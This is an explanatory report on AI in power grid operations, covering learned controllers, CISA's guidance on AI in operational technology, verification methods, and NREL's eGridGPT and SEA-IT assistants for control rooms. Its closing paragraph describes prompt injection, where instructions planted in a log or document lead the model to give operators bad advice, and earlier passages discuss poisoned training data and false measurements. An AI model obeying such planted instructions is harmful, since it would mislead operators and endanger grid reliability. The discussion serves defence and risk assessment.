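An untrained controller makes too many mistakes to practise on a live grid, so it has to learn in a simulator. Zhang and colleagues warn that their controllers would perform worse if the simulator differed from the real network. NREL's forecasting study measured a similar gap between simulated and real homes. On simulated homes, the best transformer had an error of 43.5%, compared with 54.8% for a simple rule, but on real homes its error was higher than the rule's. Emami and colleagues attribute part of the gap to simulated residents who behaved more predictably than real people. On a sample of 100 real homes, retraining on several months of readings from each home reduced the error from 79.4% to 77.2%, just below the rule's 78.5%.

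Staged testing can reveal some of these differences before they cause harm. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) describes the stages for systems that control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with security agencies in the United States and six other countries. An operator would try the AI first on a system built for testing, then on more realistic equipment, including hardware-in-the-loop, and only then on the working system. NREL already has a laboratory for the second stage, and used it for AES.

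Performance during rare events is harder to test. Training maximizes the average reward, and a disaster in one run out of 10,000 barely changes that average. Zhang and colleagues trained on 30 days of wind and solar data and tested on the following seven, so their results are weak evidence of performance in other seasons or unusual storms. In RL2Grid, lines fail at random, but Marchesini and colleagues note that real operators must be able to withstand the loss of any single component, and they recommend testing every such failure or searching for the most damaging ones. The synthetic examples that Choi and colleagues propose could add variety, but a model trained on only a few ice storms may generate unrealistic ones.

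A fallback is therefore necessary even after good tests. CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI, for example when the AI's performance drops too far. On a distribution circuit, feedback-based optimization could take over. But the failure has to be detected soon enough, and CISA warns that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Staff who rely on the AI may also lose the skill to run the equipment manually.

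### Falsified data

CISA's guidance covers attacks that feed a model false measurements while it is running and attacks that corrupt its training data. False measurements also threaten conventional controllers, including those in AES. Corrupted training data is a particular problem for learned controllers because it can introduce a fault long before anyone installs the system.

The load-restoration controller tolerated bad forecasts, but the forecast errors were random, so this does not show that it could withstand an attack. An attacker could make every forecast too high just as the battery was running out, leading the controller to restore loads it could not keep supplied.

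CISA recommends comparing the AI's output with independent sensors, logging the system's inputs and outputs, and testing it with simulated attacks. It also prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. A forecasting tool can work that way, but a controller can't because it has to send commands to equipment, so it still depends on the limits built into the devices.

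### Verifying a learned controller

The neural network in the load-restoration study has more than 100,000 adjustable weights. An engineer cannot work out from them what the controller will do in every situation, the way they could from a governor's one-line rule. Zhang and colleagues tested the controller on 504 scenarios for each level of forecast error, which gives a good estimate of its average performance but does not prove how it will perform in untested cases.

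Nadeem, Bahavarnia and Taha (2025), in *Wide-Area Feedback Control for Renewables-Heavy Power Systems*, compared RL with a method that does provide a proof. The researchers, who are at Vanderbilt University and not NREL, designed controllers to damp the swings that follow a sudden change in demand or sunlight. Both methods produced a rule of the same form:

control signal = normal setting − K × (current state − normal state)

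K is a table of numbers that determines how strongly each power plant responds to each deviation. Reinforcement learning (RL) finds K by trial and error. The conventional method, Lyapunov-based design, searches for K together with a measure of the grid's distance from its resting point, similar to the energy of a swinging pendulum. If that measure always shrinks after a disturbance, the grid must settle, so finding a K that makes it shrink proves that the modelled grid is stable.

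| Test | Existing controls only | Lyapunov-based design added | RL added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency deviation, 9-bus grid, 70% more demand | 0.90 Hz | 0.24 Hz | 0.22 Hz |
| Frequency deviation, 9-bus grid, 60% more demand and 10% less sunlight | 1.14 Hz | 0.16 Hz | 0.17 Hz |
| Time to compute the controller, 9-bus grid | – | 2.2 seconds | 6.3 hours |
| Time to compute the controller, 39-bus grid | – | 53 seconds | 8.3 hours |

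The two methods controlled frequency about equally well, but RL took thousands of times longer on the smaller grid and hundreds of times longer on the larger one. Nadeem and colleagues see RL's main advantage as not needing an accurate model of the grid, whereas the conventional, Lyapunov-based controller needs recalibrating after any large change. But recomputing the conventional controller took less than a minute, and the RL controller still needed a model because it learned from about 4,000 runs on a simulated 9-bus grid. These results favour the conventional method where engineers have a usable model.

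The proof applies only to the modelled grid, so field tests are still needed. Nadeem and colleagues also cite recent work that builds Lyapunov conditions into RL training, which could give learned controllers a similar guarantee. Explanation tools are a weaker remedy because CISA considers it an open question whether they are good enough for industrial control. CISA also warns that AI systems may not meet existing safety certification standards.

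### Official guidance

US agencies were still working out how to assess these risks in late 2024. An executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, had required federal agencies to evaluate the risks of AI to critical infrastructure and report them to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Government Accountability Office's *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024) found the department's instructions for those assessments inadequate. The Department of Energy now runs a programme to develop AI for energy security, described in its *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*.

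CISA's guidance is more specific, though voluntary. The agency advises operators to consider first whether an established tool would meet their needs. If they choose AI, it recommends that they keep an inventory of the AI's components, require suppliers to disclose where their products use AI, and remain able to switch it off. CISA also says that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

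The recommendation to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop is the hardest to reconcile with autonomous control, because a fast controller leaves no time for a person to approve each action. For that kind of control, CISA suggests safety thresholds that trigger human intervention. An operator could approve a safe range in advance, let the controller work within it, and take over when the controller reaches the limit of that range.

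## eGridGPT: a language-model assistant for control room operators

Unlike AES and the learned controllers, eGridGPT only gives advice. NREL designed it to answer an operator's questions, suggest actions and simulate their effects. The operator needs enough time and information to recognise a bad answer.

NREL argues that operators need the assistant because they have too much to read in an emergency. Besides NERC's standards, they must follow regional rules, market manuals and their own utility's procedures, which together run to several thousand pages, according to Choi and colleagues. SCADA also raises an alarm when a measurement crosses its limit, and the operator has to work out the cause. In their November 2024 report, Choi and colleagues estimated that the Texas winter storm of February 2021 could have produced more than 100,000 alarms a day, compared with about 1,000 on an average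 day. They based the estimate on the number of components in the Texas network, not on alarm logs. Utilities have asked EMS vendors to solve the alarm problem for more than a decade, with little progress.

### From question to recommendation

The design draws on the psychologist Gary Klein's account of how experienced people, such as firefighters, make quick decisions. They recognise that a situation resembles an earlier one and start from what worked then. eGridGPT is meant to help operators find similar past events and test possible responses.

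Choi and colleagues set out the process in eleven steps. For example, suppose a line with a limit of 100 MW is carrying 110 MW. Moving 1 MW of generation from a power station at the sending end to one at the receiving end takes 0.5 MW off the line.

| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator asks a question | How can I bring this line below its limit? |
| 2 | SCADA, state estimation and contingency analysis supply live data | The line is carrying 110 MW |
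| 3 | The language model drafts suggestions, which the operator cannot yet see | Move 10 MW of generation, move 30 MW, or disconnect the line |
| 4 and 5 | A digital twin, a simulation of the grid, tests each suggestion | The line would carry 105 MW, 95 MW or nothing |
| 6 | The operator receives the most viable options and assesses them | Moving 10 MW drops out because the line would still be overloaded |
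| 7 | The operator can add a complication, and the twin runs again | What if rising demand adds 4 MW to the line? |
| 8 | The software records the results | Moving 30 MW leaves 99 MW on the line, but disconnecting it overloads its neighbours |
| 9 | A filter removes options that could cause serious disruption | Disconnecting the line drops out |
| 10 | The operator sees the options that remain | Move 30 MW |
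| 11 | The operator decides | The operator orders the change or chooses something else |

Choi and colleagues loosely call the simulation check "reinforcement learning". Its results only determine which suggestions reach the operator and do not train the model.

In the November report, an "orchestrator" decides which program to run and when. If an operator asked whether the grid would remain stable after a fault, the orchestrator could write a short Python program to collect the necessary files and start a stability study. If the study showed outages spreading, the orchestrator could write another program to look for a safer generation schedule.

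### Training on local machines

NREL starts with open models, such as Llama 3 and Mistral, that a utility can run on its own computers. The plan has three training stages. The first covers general power engineering and publicly available grid data, and the second covers the operating procedures of NERC, regional bodies, market operators and state regulators. The third takes place inside the utility and uses its own logs, reports, procedures and network data.

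The utility can give the model its own material in two ways. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights using examples. Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Retrieval works better for rules that change, because the utility can replace an outdated document without retraining the model. The operator can also read the passage an answer is based on.

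The early stages require a supercomputer, and NREL used its own, Kestrel. The laboratory hopes to save each utility months of work and millions of dollars by supplying a ready-made base model. It ultimately wants eGridGPT to run on a laptop.

Choi and colleagues write that they test the trained model on the exams that NERC sets for human operators, but neither their report nor the laboratory's later presentations on eGridGPT include scores. The closest evidence comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which tested leading language models on questions written and reviewed by 94 specialists in 35 areas of power engineering. Accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points on open-ended questions. EPRI did not test eGridGPT, and newer models may do better, but operators ask open-ended questions in an emergency, so an exam score alone would not be enough to judge the model.

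### The digital twin

NREL's digital twin uses Real-Time Analytics for Grids (RTAG), a simulator that the laboratory built on General Electric's commercial energy management system software. The twin has a realistic basis because it uses the same kind of detailed network model as a working control room.

| | Western Interconnection (2019 model) | Southwest Power Pool's model of the Eastern Interconnection (2024) |
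|---|---|---|
| Substations | 8,387 | 15,564 |
| Buses | 15,973 | 22,275 |
| Lines | 11,006 | 34,931 |
| Generating units | 3,526 | 3,304 |

Agreements with grid organizations gave Choi and colleagues years of past operating data for the western network but only days for the eastern one. RTAG can replay these periods, including times of heavy summer and winter demand. A utility using eGridGPT would need a twin of its own network that followed current conditions. Many control rooms have trained operators on simulators since the 1970s, which gives them a starting point.

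NREL also wants to use the twin during training. It could grade the model's answers and generate examples of rare events for which there is little real data.

### Matching equipment names

NREL has published one preliminary result for eGridGPT, on a task that engineers do away from the control desk. Utilities keep separate network models for operations and planning. The operating model includes every switch and breaker, while the planning model merges connected equipment into single points. The same equipment often has different names and numbers in the two models, sometimes even within one utility. Engineers have to match the two models before they can study a real event in the planning model. Choi and colleagues say this usually takes regional staff several weeks.

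The researchers used Mistral 7B, a small open language model, for the job. They prompted it to find similar names in the two models and then check that the area or company also matched. It produced the list within a minute.

They then used the list to copy measurements and switch positions from the operating model into the planning model. They checked the result by simulating one event in both models and comparing the power flow on one major transmission path and the frequency at one 500-kilovolt bus. The results were very similar, and Choi and colleagues concluded that the match confirmed the mapping's accuracy and could satisfy NERC's standard for validating models.

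That conclusion goes too far, because the report gives no error rate and no count of correct, wrong and missing matches. An error at a small substation could have almost no effect on a major path hundreds of kilometres away. In a network the size of RTAG's western model, a 1% error rate would mean about 84 wrongly matched substations. The comparison of a minute with several weeks also leaves out the time engineers would need to check the list. The report gives no results for an ordinary text-comparison program.

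The result is still promising for this kind of clerical work. Matching the models faster would let planners build a realistic case for each of the 8,760 hours in a year. But the test provides almost no evidence about how well the language model would advise operators in an emergency. It did not have to interpret alarms, choose between actions or apply a procedure, and no operator had to decide under pressure whether to trust it.

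The November report describes another experiment, in which five language-model agents negotiated a plan to reduce electricity use at peak times. One represented the utility, one the market and one the customers, while the other two criticised the plan and summarised the discussion. Choi and colleagues say the agents agreed on a plan that met the consumption limit, but the report gives no numbers.

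### The alarm tool and later work

Choi's *AVEVA PI System + AI* (April 2025) presented a proof of concept in which eGridGPT exchanged information with control room applications. NLR's *Co-Simulation Meets AI* (July 2025), a conference talk, covered the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call other software. Its abstract listed less downtime and greater efficiency as expected benefits but included no results.

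The laboratory has since concentrated on alarms. Its SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool (SEA-IT) uses a language model to group alarms, explain their possible causes and suggest what to do. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) gives an example in which an operator asks it to check the alarms and run a simulation. The tool reports that measurements from many substations have stopped, lines are overloading and frequency is falling. It offers to restart the data link, rerun the power-flow calculation and change generator output, and the operator answers yes or no to each. It then warns that an energy emergency may be developing and brings up the relevant NERC procedure.

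Changing generator output alters the flow of power, unlike restarting a data link or rerunning a calculation. It is unclear from Kroposki's slides whether a "yes" would directly send the command to change output. If it did, SEA-IT would be carrying out actions after approval, which the original eGridGPT design does not allow.

In the talk *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) said that by June 2026 SEA-IT was running on local computers with DOE funding, and listed the remaining obstacles. Existing control room software cannot do many calculations in parallel, and utilities often need regulators' approval to recover the cost of new hardware from customers. Confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of training sets. Language models give probable answers, but the grid obeys physical laws, and the training data may not include the extreme events in which operators most need help. Choi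 also questioned whether AI could meet NERC's certification requirements and whether people would be comfortable with it, comparing this to choosing between a driverless Waymo and an Uber.

There is no record of eGridGPT or SEA-IT being used in a working control room, or of any trial that measured how they affected operators' decisions. Choi reported interest from utilities in 2025. In October 2026, NLR's *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid* described AI agents for grid studies as still in development, and its only citation for eGridGPT was the 2024 report.

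The Genesis Mission allows the work on eGridGPT to continue indirectly. In March 2026, *Genesis Mission's AI-Driven Research To Strengthen US Grid* (Coad, 2026) described eGridGPT as previous work that would help a team from several national laboratories build AI for grid analysis. One of the team's aims is to speed up studies of storms that disable several components at once. In July, NLR (2026) announced that it had received 12 Genesis awards. It leads four, on vibration, semiconductors, the water cycle and fuel cells. NLR's *Genesis Mission* also lists projects led by partners, including one led by the University of Alaska Fairbanks on real-time AI for utilities in Alaska.

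### Similar tools elsewhere

Choi and colleagues made too broad a claim when they called their May 2024 report the first research effort to apply large language models to decisions in the power grid control room. Three months earlier, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another DOE laboratory, had announced a language-model tool for grid operators in *ChatGrid* (2024). The tool searches a database in response to questions about generation, voltage or power flow and displays the answer visually, according to GlobalSpec's *AI to aid power grid operators*. It used synthetic data. NREL proposed going further than ChatGrid by recommending actions and testing them in a simulation.

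Other organizations have since developed similar tools. Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind also lets users run established analysis software through conversation, and *GridMind* (2025) calls it an early prototype. EPRI's *Control Room of the Future* includes a narrower application that lets users query alarm text. Some tools may be closer to everyday use than eGridGPT. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an article by the software vendor OATI, describes three deployments moving from pilot to production. In July 2026, PNNL (2026) announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to evaluate AI tools that help operators respond to emergencies.

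### How well the safeguards would work

Language models sometimes produce confident but false statements, known as hallucinations. The digital twin is a good defence against recommendations that would not fix the problem. If the model recommends moving 10 MW of generation in the example above, the simulation will show that the line remains overloaded. But the twin cannot detect a misquoted NERC procedure or a better option that the model overlooked. Showing the original passage would help with misquotation, and a utility could run a conventional optimization alongside the language model to look for missed options.

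Errors can also enter when the software turns a correct calculation into a sentence. One of Choi's slides includes a sample answer in which the flow on a transmission path can increase "to 1,224 MW from 2,453 MW". The path's rating is 3,675 MW, so the flow can evidently increase by about 1,220 MW, but the sentence literally describes a cut of half. Simulating the underlying numbers would not have caught this mistake, whether a person or the software wrote the sentence. The software should also check the final wording, or show the operator the numbers in a fixed table.

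The twin may be wrong. Suppose it assumes that moving 1 MW of generation takes 0.5 MW off the overloaded line, when it really takes off 0.3 MW. Moving 30 MW would pass the twin's check with a predicted flow of 95 MW, but the real line would still carry 101 MW. Missing measurements and outdated breaker positions could cause similar errors. Choi and colleagues add that the inverter models for large solar plants are often black boxes, so the plants can behave unexpectedly during a disturbance. Using one twin for both training and checking would increase the risk, because the language model could learn the twin's errors and the check would then miss them. Engineers can reduce this risk by regularly comparing the twin's predictions with what happened on the real grid and by checking important recommendations on a separate model.

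The operator is the last safeguard and the hardest to assess. eGridGPT is supposed to be most useful when operators are overwhelmed, which is also when they have the least time to question it. After a long run of good recommendations, an operator may start approving them automatically, especially if approval takes only a "yes". Choi and colleagues want the software to explain its reasoning so that operators will trust it. Explanations can expose a faulty assumption, but a convincing explanation of a wrong answer could make an operator more likely to accept it. NREL's reports on eGridGPT don't describe any test of how often operators approve wrong recommendations. A utility could run one in a training simulator by mixing wrong recommendations with good ones and counting how many of the wrong ones operators approve.

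Keeping the decision with the operator also makes the operator accountable for it, at least formally. Choi and colleagues propose logs that record the time of each action and whether it came from eGridGPT or a person. Such logs would help investigators, but not an operator who has to justify a decision and cannot trace how the software reached its advice. The November report therefore calls for certification of AI tools. It suggests the operator exam, performance standards for particular tasks such as contingency analysis, and independent security audits. These proposals are sensible, but in June 2026 Choi still listed certification among the obstacles.

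Running the model locally keeps sensitive network data inside the utility. Kroposki states that NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, its security rules for the bulk grid, currently allow "no cloud service". The May 2024 report says only that local models help a utility comply, which could be true even if the rules allowed cloud services under strict conditions. Kroposki's statement is therefore best treated as the laboratory's reading of the standards. Kroposki also expects future control rooms to combine local and cloud computing.

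Running the model on local computers does not remove every security risk. An attacker who could insert text into a log or document might include instructions that the model then follows, which is called prompt injection. The model might then give operators bad advice. If it could also write programs and call control room software, the attack could do more damage, so a utility would need to restrict which tools the model can use and prevent it from sending commands to equipment.
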